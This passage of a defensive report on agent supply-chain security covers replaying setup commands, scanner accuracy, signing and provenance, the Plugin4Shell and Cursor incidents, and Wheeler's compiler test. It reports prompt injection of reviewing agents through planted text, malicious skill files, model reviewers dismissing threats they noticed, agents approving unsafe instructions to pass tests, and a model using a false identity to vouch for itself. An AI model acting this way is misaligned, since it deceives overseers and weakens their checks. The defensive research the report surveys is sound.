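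Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which applies the same idea to single commands. It runs each command in a container, records the effects, and asks a model whether they fit the user's request. If they don't, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote an important file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

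Deleted files are easy to see in a recording, so Caper might work less well against subtler harm. Its test containers also had no network access, but a setup contract has to download things. A reviewer would need a list of expected download sites and would have to explain every other connection.

A harmful command may also do nothing during the replay. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a recording without malicious actions doesn't prove that a skill is harmless. Some malware checks whether it is in a test environment, and the npm detectors that Guo and colleagues studied caught only about 52% of it on average. But 80.3% of the malicious npm packages in that study used no evasion, so a recording should expose much of the malware in circulation.

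### How carefully people review

Someone still has to look at the recording and the commands, and developers who review code carefully don't always review an agent's actions with the same care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or going online, without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did so, but the difference was not statistically significant.

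Knowing about the danger didn't make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

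Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that Wu, Chen and colleagues cite. Most of those requests are probably fine, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time.

A contract avoids part of this problem because the reviewer reads one set of commands once, at a time they choose, instead of answering prompts all day during other work. The survey also found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of what changed) were less likely to approve privileged commands or access to secrets without scrutiny. Version control provides a diff for every revision of a contract.

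Passing tests can make a reviewer less alert, though. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found mistakes that caused the automatic checks to fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the mistake and were still highly confident. A successful replay could have the same effect on someone reviewing a contract, which is another reason to read the commands first.

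### What scanners catch

A scanner searches files for suspicious patterns, and some scanners also use a language model. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 1,477 skills. The table combines some of its results with those of Truong-Le and colleagues, who used 140 skills. Qwen and GPT are families of language models.

| Detector | Skills tested | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
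|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 1,477 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Cisco's scanner, serious alerts only | 1,477 | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's scanner, any alert | 140 | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 | 1,477 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Cisco's scanner with the smaller Qwen3:8B | 140 | 85% | 67% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 1,477 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 1,477 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

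Cisco's scanner appears four times with very different results. The two teams tested different skills and defined an alarm differently. A vendor could quote either 36% or 91% for the scanner without a model, so a detection rate means little unless it comes with the false-alarm rate and a description of the test.

A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on who wrote the test files. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduces a scanner called SkillFortify, which caught 92.6% of malicious skills and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. But those harmless skills were generated for the test and did nothing suspicious. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered skills from many public sources and found that detectors did much worse on sources they had not been trained on. The best detector they trained still caught 95.6% of the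 malicious skills from unfamiliar sources, but it wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Of the three ready-made scanners they also tried, the settings that raised very few false alarms caught only a small fraction of the malicious skills, while the more sensitive scanner wrongly flagged many harmless ones.

Setup contracts will probably be harder for scanners to judge than skills are, because they consist largely of installation commands. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms, and 261 of them were about installing software or running code from elsewhere. In one case, a scanner flagged the official installation command of a well-known tool because someone might compromise the download site. Yang and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a setup command is malicious without inspecting the code it installs.

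Scanners often disagree, so using several doesn't settle whether a skill is safe. *Context Matters* (2026) compares five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner.

### Asking another model to review the contract

Skill-vetter, a set of instructions for a coding agent to carry out a security review, has the best result in the table. The agent reads every file and judges whether each sensitive action serves the skill's stated purpose. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the agent could not run code or use the web, which is a sensible restriction for any model that reads a suspicious file.

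A review with Qwen3.6 cost about a tenth of a US cent and took 78 seconds. A review with GPT-5.4 cost about 50 cents, but GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged almost five times as many harmless skills.

Across the three models, skill-vetter missed malicious skills 177 times. In 151 of those cases, the model had noticed the threat but dismissed it as harmless or outside its task. SICA's reviewers similarly approved an unsafe instruction because it helped the agent pass its tests. A verdict of "safe" leaves out what the model dismissed, so a team that uses a model as a reviewer should ask it to list everything it noticed, including what it dismissed, and have a person read the list.

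Models also judge a file better when they have something to compare it with. One of the npm detectors that Guo and colleagues tested, IntelGuard, retrieves reports of known malware and asks the model whether the new package behaves similarly. A second detector asked the same model to judge the code alone, and the share of malware it caught was 49 percentage points lower. For a contract, useful comparisons would include the project's official installation guide and its CI configuration.

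A contract's notes could still mislead the model reviewing it. The AI Now Institute misled Claude Code and Codex in the same way, with text planted in the library they were assessing. Having the model review the commands before it sees the notes might reduce the danger, but nobody seems to have tested this on contracts.

### When almost every file is harmless

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if bad files are rare. *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a scanner built by Workloft, which runs an AI agent that holds real passwords. The scanner checks the instruction files and settings that such agents load. It caught all ten poisoned files that the team planted, but wrongly flagged three of the team's 116 real files, or 2.6%.

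Now suppose that one file in 1,000 is bad, and imagine scanning 100,000 files:

- 100 files are bad, and the scanner catches all of them.
- 99,900 files are harmless, and the scanner flags 2.6% of them, which is about 2,580.

That makes about 2,680 alarms, of which 2,580 (96%) are false. Even though the scanner flagged every bad file, a flagged file is probably harmless.

The scanner would probably do worse in real use, because the team that wrote it also wrote the planted files and knew what it looked for. Ten files is also a small sample. A scanner that catches only 74% of bad files would still catch all ten about one time in 20. Workloft itself says that an attack written in plain language, with none of the usual signs, could get through.

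One bad file in 1,000 is a realistic assumption for public skill collections. Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious in a collection of 98,380, and confirmed 95, about one in 1,000 of the whole collection. At that frequency, 98 to 99 of every 100 alarms would be false with skill-vetter's best rates. Nakibly and Babo also got mostly false alarms when they searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. Of the 123 matches left after filtering, 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or people discussing attacks.

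A scanner can avoid this if its makers tune it to flag very few harmless packages. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector tuned to flag only about one harmless package in 1,000. In a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages from PyPI, it found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day. Malicious packages were about as rare as in the example, but more than half the alarms were real. The trial doesn't show how many malicious packages the detector missed at this setting.

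For a team with a few dozen contracts, false alarms are only a nuisance. At Workloft's rate, 200 contracts would produce about five false alarms, which a person could check in an afternoon. Workloft reduces the work by scanning only files that are new or have changed since the last scan, although a file that was already poisoned when the team began scanning would count as normal.

When a scanner passes a file, that is also evidence that the file is safe. If one file in 1,000 is bad and a scanner has skill-vetter's best rates, about one in 13,000 of the files it passes will be bad. But this assumes that attackers don't tailor their files to the scanner, and all six detectors that Yang and colleagues tested are open source, so attackers could test their files against them first.

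## Checking who made the contract and whether it has changed

A reviewer can vouch only for the version of a contract that they read. If somebody edits setup.sh an hour later, or a server delivers a different copy, the review no longer applies to what the agents run. Engineers have long had this problem with software packages, and the tools they use for it also work on contracts, since a contract is a small folder of files. The table shows what five common defences can establish.

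| Defence | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The files are exactly the ones that someone hashed earlier | Who made them, and whether they were safe |
| Signature | The holder of a particular secret key signed them | Whether the signer understood them, or had lost control of the key |
| Sigstore | A particular account signed them at a particular time, and the signature is in a public log | Whether the account's owner was the person using it |
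| in-toto | The declared parties carried out the declared steps on the declared files | Whether they did the steps well |
| SLSA build levels | How well the build process was protected against tampering | Whether the material that went into it was harmless |

### Hashing the whole folder

Suppose a writing agent has produced a .bootstrap folder for the small Python web application used as an example earlier. A program can hash each file, put the names and hashes in a list, and then hash the list:

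h = H(n<sub>1</sub>, H(f<sub>1</sub>), …, n<sub>k</sub>, H(f<sub>k</sub>))

Here n<sub>1</sub> to n<sub>k</sub> are the file names, f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>k</sub> are the files' contents, and H is the hash function. Editing, adding, removing or renaming a file changes h. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different folder with the same h.

The list has to include the repair notes and the failure playbook, since agents follow those too.

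The approved value of h also needs protection, because an attacker who can edit the contract can edit a hash stored beside it. The team should keep the approved hash somewhere with stricter access, such as a settings file that only administrators can change. An ordinary program should compare the contract's current hash with the approved one before the agent opens the folder, because an agent that has already read a poisoned note might ignore a failed check.

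### Four agents that did not check the pin

In 2026, four popular coding agents skipped that comparison when they installed plugins, which are packages that add abilities to an agent. A plugin marketplace can pin each plugin to a commit, which is a saved state of a repository. Git, the most common version control system, identifies each commit by a 40-character hash. A reviewer reads the code at the pinned commit, and every agent is then supposed to install exactly that code.

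On 17 September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore give users different code while the agent reported a correct installation. The attack required that control, but AIR had already reported that 925 skills in use had been hijacked through their repositories.

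After the download, the agent should have checked which commit was on the disk and stopped if it differed from the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as a one-line fix. The fix has to be in the agent because the agent turns the pin into files. Even a careful marketplace therefore could not fully protect its users.

| Agent | Status by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
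| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

AIR had told all four vendors in June. Anthropic released a fixed version that month, but Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in that version's nine release notes. OpenAI's list of changes did include the new check. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation described pinned installations as immune to later changes in the plugin's repository, which would have misled even a careful customer.

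AIR calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but its own earlier report covered the hijacked skills, which also reached agents through their suppliers. AIR also sells a product that it says protected its customers. Still, the two fixes confirm that the flaw was real, and a program that loads contracts could easily have the same one. A team can test for it by giving the program a harmless contract that doesn't match its pin and checking that the program rejects it.

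### The altered extension in Cursor's marketplace

The next month, an attacker replaced Anthropic's genuine Claude Code extension with a malicious file in the place where users downloaded it. The extension lets people use the agent inside a code editor. Cursor serves such extensions from a cache of stored copies, and the originals come from Open VSX, a public collection.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, says that the attacker used a stolen credential to put altered copies of the extension directly in the cache. The copies were never on Open VSX. They were available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer. Cursor's *Security notice* says that errors in the code would have prevented that access except in highly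 unusual circumstances, but the extension still sent details about the computer to the attacker.

The editor, or the server before it, should have compared each copy with a hash or signature that the publisher had sent by a separate route. Open VSX had the clean originals, so the comparison would have shown a difference.

Cursor ended the incident by removing the altered copies, replacing its credentials, confirming that its other extensions were authentic and rebuilding the marketplace. But its list of completed measures doesn't include a new check at installation, so it isn't clear whether an editor would now reject an altered copy if another attacker got into the cache.

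The first notice named only version 2.1.313, and the later one added 2.1.312, so someone who had searched only for 2.1.313 could have missed an infected machine. Likewise, "version 12" is only a label for a contract, so identifying the exact file requires its hash.

### Signatures and the public log

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it, but not who approved it. To show that, the approver signs the hash h with a secret key. The consuming agent's machine keeps a short list of the public keys it accepts for contracts, each of which matches a signer's secret key.

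A contract could carry three signatures. The service that ran the writing agent signs to confirm that the contract came from one of its jobs. The verifier program signs to confirm that this exact folder passed a clean replay, and a maintainer signs after reading the contract. If the team accepts any one of these signatures as enough, it will eventually run a contract that nobody has read.

The agent should also have its own identity. If it works on a developer's laptop and signs with the developer's key, nobody can later tell whether a person or the agent approved the contract.

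Long-lived secret keys are hard to manage, and a thief can use a stolen one for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids them. The signer logs in with an existing account belonging to a person or an automated build job, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The signer signs the file, the signature goes into a public, searchable log, and the signer discards the key. Later, a program checks the signature and the account name, and confirms that the log entry dates from those ten minutes.

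The log makes misuse harder to hide. If an intruder signs a contract in a maintainer's name, the entry stays in the log, where the maintainer can find it, though somebody has to look. Sigstore doesn't stop a thief who has the maintainer's login, and package worms such as Shai-Hulud spread by stealing these logins.

### Recording each step with in-toto

Signatures on separate files don't show that the work happened in the right order. A maintainer might have approved one draft while the verifier replayed another. To connect the steps, the in-toto framework has the project's owner sign a plan, called a layout, that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and how files pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out.

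For the Python application, the layout could look like this:

| Step | Who signs | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The service that runs the writing agent | The repository at one commit, and the base container image | A folder with hash h |
| Replay | The verifier program | The folder with hash h, and a fresh container | A log in which the required stages pass |
| Review | A maintainer | The folder with hash h, and the replay log | A signed approval |

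When an agent wants to use the contract, in-toto's verification program checks that the owner signed the layout and that it hasn't expired. It then checks that an authorised party signed each step and used the expected commands, and that each step had the right input and output files. If someone altered the folder between the replay and the review, h would change and verification would fail. The expiry date is also useful because contracts go stale.

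The in-toto specification recommends keeping the mechanism that produces the records separate from the one that does the work. An agent that writes a contract therefore should not fill in its own record, although BootstrapAgent's agents do this with the evidence map. It would be better for the program that runs the agent to log every file the agent opens and every address it contacts.

These records show who did what. CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment* states that in-toto does not provide advice on how to perform the steps. The records are equally valid whether a maintainer approves 40 contracts in ten minutes or spends an hour on each.

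### SLSA's build levels

All of this depends on the machine that makes the records. If the agent writing the contract is misled and can reach the signing key, it could sign anything. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for protecting builds and describing them honestly. The first three columns of the table follow *Build* in version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, and the last column applies them to a contract.

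| Level | Requirement | Main concern | For a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None | A folder with no record of its origin |
| L1 | Provenance showing how the package was built | Mistakes and missing documentation | A list of inputs saved with the folder |
| L2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build | A hosted service runs the writing agent and signs the list |
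| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build | The agent's container can't reach the signing key or interfere with other jobs |

L0 is meant for software that people build and run on one machine for development or testing, so it is probably enough for a contract that one developer's agent writes and uses on the same laptop. A contract that 200 agents share should meet L3, mainly because the agent writing it runs commands it has just found in a README or on a web page, often with full rights over its container. If the signing key is in that container, an attacker could steal it through a single malicious command.

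Contracts are also hard to classify under SLSA, because an agent generates them, as a build generates a package, but the team then stores them with the source code and people edit them by hand. Version 1.2 of SLSA restored a separate set of levels for source code, in which Level 2 covers history and provenance and Level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls. A team would need both the build levels and the source levels, because the build record no longer describes the contract once a person has edited it.

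SLSA also suggests a format for a signed summary of a completed verification. One service could check a contract's whole history and sign the result, and the 200 agents would then check only that signature. This would save a lot of repeated work, but it would make the service's signing key as valuable to an attacker as the contract.

### A correctly signed bad contract

None of these checks would stop a harmful package if the writing agent took it from a false README and a maintainer who trusted the same README approved the contract. The hash would match, all three signatures would be genuine and in the public log, the in-toto records would be complete, and the platform would meet L3. Every agent would correctly conclude that it had the approved contract and would install the package.

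Version 0.9 of in-toto's specification explicitly excludes the case of someone who "unwittingly introduces a vulnerability" while following every step. It also assumes that no two developers will collude in adding one or be deceived together into doing so. This assumption is often reasonable for people, because two reviewers may have different experience and suspicions, but it is much weaker for two copies of one model reading the same README. If the layout requires two reviews, at least one should come from a person or from a model that works from different evidence.

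Signatures are still useful after such an attack. If the records list every file the agent read, the team can find the false README and look for other contracts that relied on it.

An authorised person can also mean harm. XZ Utils is a compression program found in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on the project for more than two years and eventually gained a maintainer's permissions, after other accounts, probably fake, pressured the original maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that could have let an attacker take control of affected machines through OpenSSH, a common tool for logging in to them remotely.

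A check of who made the release would have found Jia Tan, a legitimate maintainer. Provenance might have helped somewhat, because one altered build script was in the release archives but not in the public repository, and comparing the two would have exposed it. But other malicious files were in the repository, which Jia Tan also had permission to change.

The developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor in March, when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. By then the backdoor had reached development versions of the major Linux distributions but was not yet widespread on production systems. A side effect also exposed Thompson's compiler, which grew each time it compiled itself.

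Requiring two approvals would help against a single dishonest maintainer, provided the approvals come from two different people. The accounts that supported Jia Tan may all have belonged to the same group, and Claude Mythos 5 used a false second identity to vouch for itself in the UK test. So the keys that can approve contracts should belong to people the team knows, and agents should not be able to access those keys or add new ones.

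### A fixed contract can install changing software

The hash of a contract covers the text of its commands, not the software they download. If setup.sh installs a database library without specifying a version, it gets whichever version is current that day, so the installed software can change while the contract's hash and signatures stay valid.

An environment with many unpinned packages is likely to change even if each package probably won't. If a project has 80 unpinned packages, each with an independent 10% chance of a new version in a given month, the probability that a replay one month after the review installs exactly the software the reviewer tested is 0.9 to the power of 80, or about one in 4,600.

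Red Hat (2026) warned in August that Claude Code plugins could also update without a version pin or hash, so anyone who repeated the installation got whatever was in the repository at the time. Red Hat also points out that trust passes down a chain in which a skill runs a command, which calls a script, which contacts a server, although the user agreed only to the first installation.

The remedy is to pin every item in the chain by its hash, including the base container image and the packages that other packages need. Lockfiles can do much of this, and Python's installer, pip, has a mode that rejects any package without a matching hash. Scripts that a command downloads and runs immediately are harder to pin, because many vendors change them without notice. The team can save a reviewed copy and have the contract run that copy instead.

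A fully pinned package doesn't receive security fixes until someone changes the pin. Pinning also preserves a bad choice. In August 2025, researchers at the security firm Binarly found that at least 35 images on Docker Hub, a public collection of container images, still contained the xz backdoor more than a year after its discovery. A contract pinned to one of them would install the backdoor every time, and the hash check would pass because the image hadn't changed.

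An attacker may also get the pin itself changed. NixOS pins its bootstrap seed, but *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes in the threat model for its altered copy of strip that an attacker could make an authorised update to the pinned seed or persuade the maintainers to accept a new one. A request to change a pin in a contract therefore needs as careful a review as a new command, even though the reviewer sees only one string of random-looking characters replacing another.

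### What a record of the agent's work can contain

Provenance for ordinary software lets someone else repeat the build and check whether the result is the same. An agent's work is much harder to repeat because the contract's text depends on inputs that people seldom record. The .bootstrap folder has a place for the repository evidence behind each command, but Fu and colleagues don't describe a file in it that records the model, the prompts or what else the agent read.

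| Input | What to record | Can someone use it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Commit hash | Yes |
| Container image and packages | Hash of each | Yes, while someone keeps copies |
| Web pages and error reports | Address, time and a saved copy | Only from the saved copy |
| Prompts, instruction files and memory | Saved copies and their hashes | Yes, but the agent may respond differently |
| Model | Exact name, version and settings | Only if the vendor still offers it, and the output may still differ |

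SLSA's format can record most of this, but even at L3 it treats the list of materials used in a build as best effort, so the list may be incomplete. A package omitted from the list can sometimes be inferred from the finished program. It is much harder to infer an omitted web page from a setup command, because the agent could have learned the command almost anywhere, including from its training data.

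Saving everything the agent saw can expose credentials. Cursor's incident began when a supplier exposed a key to stored records of coding agents' sessions. A few of those records contained passwords or other credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used them to get further into Cursor's systems. The same could happen to a team that publishes its agents' full transcripts as provenance. It is safer to remove secrets from the transcripts, keep the transcripts in restricted storage and publish only their hashes. An investigator can later check a transcript against its published hash.

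### Signing instruction files and skills

Commit pins for plugins are already in common use, and at least two of the four agents affected by Plugin4Shell now check them. Signatures on the text that agents read are much less established, and the schemes proposed so far differ in what they prove.

Seal, a small open specification for agent plugins, uses only hashes. After someone reviews a plugin, Seal hashes every file in it and saves the hashes in a list that the team keeps in its repository. Before the agent loads the plugin, a program hashes the files again and flags or blocks any change. The same method would work for contracts with almost no modification, and it requires no keys. But anyone who can change both the contract and the list can defeat it, so the team has to protect the list with strict review. There is little sign that Seal is widely used.

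Wu and colleagues propose a quarantine for shared skill libraries that adds a curator's signature. The signature would prove that the curator approved this version of a skill, but not that the curator noticed everything in it.

A common package format would make either approach easier, because a signing tool could work on the same kind of folder whichever agent will use it. *Agent Plugins 1.0*, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and the company behind Cursor published on 6 August 2026, defines such a format for skills and their connections to outside tools. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) discusses the specification alongside an experiment with 2,826 malicious skill files, in which about 96% of attacks succeeded against Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% against Qwen Code. At these rates, a check has to run before the agent loads a file.

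The usual label on code written by agents is even weaker. Claude Code can add a line to a commit naming Claude as a co-author, but anyone can type or delete that line. A signature on the commit proves which key signed it, and that key often belongs to the developer whose machine the agent was using.

These checks are effective only if they run automatically. The developer Narendranath Edara, who published a package of add-ons for coding agents, designed its protections assuming that an agent would install it for someone who might never run a verification command. Most contracts will also be loaded by agents for people who might never check them, so the program that loads them should refuse an unsigned or altered contract by default. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, also advises turning off automatic updates wherever verification of signatures and changes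 is incomplete.

A team that signs contracts should also write down what a signature means. "Approved" could mean that a maintainer read every command, or only that the tests passed. A more specific attestation could state that a named person read all the commands and notes in the folder with hash h on a given date, and traced all but two of the commands to their sources. The next reviewer could then start with those two.

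## Generating the contract a second time and comparing

A signature can't reveal a fault that the signer missed. To look for such faults, a team can have another agent write the contract independently and compare the two. A similar test already exists for compilers and can expose Thompson's attack.

### Wheeler's test for a poisoned compiler

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a test that Wheeler published in 2005 and extended in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The programmer Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in 1998.

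Suppose a team has a compiler binary, u, and the clean source code, s, that supposedly produced it. The team also needs an independent compiler, t, that can handle the same language. The test has three steps:

1. Compile s with t. This gives a new compiler, a.
2. Compile s again, this time with a. This gives another compiler, b.
3. Compare b with u, bit for bit.

As before, B(s, c) is the binary that results when compiler c compiles source s, so

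a = B(s, t) and b = B(s, a)

and u passes if b = u.

A common objection is that two different compilers hardly ever produce the same binary. Wheeler agrees, and compiles twice for this reason. Even if u is honest, a will differ from it because t generates different machine code, but both come from s, so they should do the same job. Two C compilers may turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different binaries, but both will print 4. In Wheeler's test, the program is itself a compiler, and its output is the binary it makes from a given source.

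If the compiler being checked is honest, it and a second compiler produce the same binary from its source code, and that binary is identical to the compiler being checked. If it is poisoned in Thompson's way, compiling the source with it reproduces the poisoned compiler, while compiling the source with the second compiler gives a clean one, so the comparison fails.

The 2005 version works only for a compiler built from its own source code. Many compilers are built by an older version or by a different compiler, so the 2009 version adds the source of this "parent". The team compiles the parent's source with t, then uses the result to compile s. Wheeler tried the test on GCC, a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, and a deliberately poisoned version of the Lisp compiler, which the test exposed.

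### What the test assumes and what a match proves

Wheeler gives a formal proof that a match means the binary corresponds to its source, provided that certain assumptions hold. The main ones are:

- The independent compiler translates the parent's source correctly.
- The parent compiler always gives the same output for the same input. The independent compiler doesn't have to.
- Nothing in the tools or machines used for the test, including the program that compares the binaries, interferes with the result.

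The independent compiler may be malicious, as long as its malicious code does nothing during this test. It can also be slow and lack most features, because it only has to compile one program. The defender can choose it after the attack, so an attacker would have had to guess which compiler the defender would pick and poison that one as well. Repeating the test with several independent compilers makes the attack even harder.

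A match doesn't prove that the compiler is harmless. In 2016, developers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. Wheeler says his test typically couldn't detect such additions. After a match, someone still has to read the compiler's source, but they can rely on it as a description of the binary.

A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either. It shows that at least one assumption is false, and the cause may be harmless, such as a date stored in the binary. When Wheeler tested the small C compiler, he found an ordinary bug in how it handled some numbers.

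### Reproducible builds

Most users download binaries that someone else has built, and an intruder on the build machine could alter those binaries without touching the source. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) aims to make every build of a given source produce an identical result, so that several outside parties can build the program and check that their results match.

Such checks now run continuously. In February, Reproducible Builds described reproduce.debian.net, a service introduced over the previous year that independently rebuilds the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. By May, the project was reporting that Debian would ship reproducible packages starting with its next release, forky.

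Builds can be reproduced on a large scale, but not completely. Researchers rebuilt 709,816 packages from the collection behind NixOS, using snapshots from 2017 to 2023. More than 99% still built, and between 69% and 91% were identical to the originals, with that share rising over time. Build dates stored in the files caused about 15% of the mismatches.

Rebuilding a package elsewhere catches tampering confined to one machine. But if everyone who rebuilds it uses the same poisoned tool, they will all get the same poisoned binary and agree that it is correct.

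### Building from a seed small enough to read

Full-source bootstrapping avoids inherited tools almost entirely. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), the Linux distribution Guix defines software as bootstrappable if it doesn't depend on a binary that nobody can build from source. Linux distributions usually start from about 250 MB of such binaries, which Guix points out is far too much to inspect. Guix replaced them on ordinary PCs with a 357-byte seed.

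That seed is a program called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, ignores any comments, and writes out the bytes they represent. Programmers can use hex0 to build hex1, a slightly more capable tool, and then use hex1 to build hex2. The chain continues through a compiler for a simple subset of C and a series of larger compilers until it reaches GCC. People can read the source of every tool in the chain.

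NixOS made the same change for ordinary PCs on 28 January 2026. In *Please review the draft for January's report*, Nieuwenhuizen (2026) traces the change to a bachelor's thesis that adapted the Guix method.

| System | Seed on ordinary PCs | Ready-made software it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Guix, in 2023 | 357 bytes | A 25 MiB program that runs the first builds, and a running Linux kernel |
| NixOS, in 2026 | 181 or 256 bytes | The Nix package manager, a running Linux kernel, and starter compilers for Rust and Go |

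The two figures for NixOS probably refer to different versions of hex0.

Helsing's *Trusting trust* shows that a seed this small can be checked completely. Helsing, a defence technology company, accounted for every byte of the 256-byte version (84 of headers and 172 of code). It made 121 checks and none failed. The seed also reproduced itself when run on its own source. The company then examined the next few tools in the chain and found only small faults, such as tools that don't notice when an input file is missing.

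Some part of the build chain always goes unchecked. Helsing built its copy of Nix with a compiler it had inherited, and it acknowledges that a backdoor in that compiler could in principle still go undetected. In *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a public NixOS chat log, NixOS developers discuss other gaps. They could build Rust starting from an independent compiler called mrustc, but it supports only version 1.74, so they would have to build about 20 versions in a row to reach the current one.

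### The dispute over the NixOS experiment

Malka and colleagues, who altered strip in the NixOS seed, argue that neither Wheeler's test nor reproducible builds would have caught the change. In Wheeler's test, they say, the defender changes the compiler but keeps the same strip, so the altered tool "sits on both sides of the comparison and cancels out". Rebuilding the system from the same seed would likewise reproduce the alteration exactly.

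Suppose that the altered strip does everything the honest one does and also adds some material, m, to each finished program. If y is the program that the honest strip would have produced, then a rebuild with the altered strip gives

suspect = y + m and rebuilt = y + m

and the two match. A rebuild with an honest strip from somewhere else gives y alone, and the difference is m.

Programmers who criticised the paper online said that Wheeler's method allows this second kind of rebuild, because the defender can vary the operating system and even the hardware along with the compiler. One of them described a test in which the defender first uses the suspect system's tools to build the package that contains strip. The defender then builds the same source on an unrelated system, with an unrelated strip, and uses the resulting tools to build the source once more. If the last result differs from the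 first, something is wrong.

The critics are right about the method. Wheeler's proof explicitly assumes a trustworthy environment, and a poisoned `strip` breaks that assumption, so the experiment doesn't refute the proof. But Malka and colleagues have identified a mistake that defenders could easily make. The name "diverse double-compiling" suggests that a second compiler is enough, and someone who changed only the compiler would have been falsely reassured.

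Another commenter wondered whether anyone could usefully compare binaries from such different systems. b10c.me's *Matching Hashes* describes building Bitcoin Core, the main program for running the Bitcoin network, with Nix and getting exactly the same binary as the official release, which is built with Guix. This took care, because the two systems have different packages and patches, and small differences in file paths, dates or versions are enough to prevent a match. The systems are also not fully independent. The bootstrap that NixOS adopted in January is a version of the one in Guix, so a flaw in their shared design could affect both.

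The critics also argue that with full-source bootstrapping, which builds strip from a tiny seed and readable source, an altered copy of strip never runs. One critic quoted the researchers as saying that the attack continues whenever an altered strip is used in the rebuild, however small the seed. He replied that this is true by definition and that a build that uses such a tool isn't a bootstrap. The sentence he quoted isn't in the conference version of the paper, which says that bootstrappable builds address the problem "at its root".

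The two sides now largely agree on this point. The remaining question is how closely real systems match the definition. NixOS, for example, still bootstraps Rust and Go from prebuilt compilers, so a compromised Rust compiler could still pass on a backdoor, but only to programs written in Rust.

### Having two agents write the contract

Nobody appears to have tested Wheeler's approach on setup contracts, but a team could adapt it by having two agents, built on models from different companies, each write a contract for the same repository. The agents should share no memory, instruction files or earlier contract, because anything they share could put the same fault in both contracts.

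Comparing the text of the two contracts would be useless. Wheeler can demand identical bits because the compiler's source code fully determines what an honest binary should be, but a repository doesn't fully determine its contract. One agent may install ten packages with a single command while the other uses ten, and both may be right. The same agent would probably write something different on a second attempt.

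The team can instead run each contract in a fresh container and compare the effects, much as Wheeler compares the output of two compilers rather than the compilers themselves.

| What to compare | Harmless differences to expect | What another difference could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Installed packages, with versions and hashes | A different installation tool | A missing dependency or an unnecessary package |
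| Files changed outside the project | Logs, caches and dates | A change that affects later sessions |
| Network addresses contacted | Different copies of the same package collection | An unexplained download or a leak of data |
| Security settings | The same setting stored in a different file | A protection that one agent turned off |
| Programs left running | A database that the tests need | Something that keeps access to the machine |
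| Tests run and passed | A different order | A test that one agent skipped |

Security settings are easy to forget when comparing two contracts. If one agent turns off certificate checks to get past an expired certificate, both contracts may install the same packages from the same addresses and differ only in their security settings.

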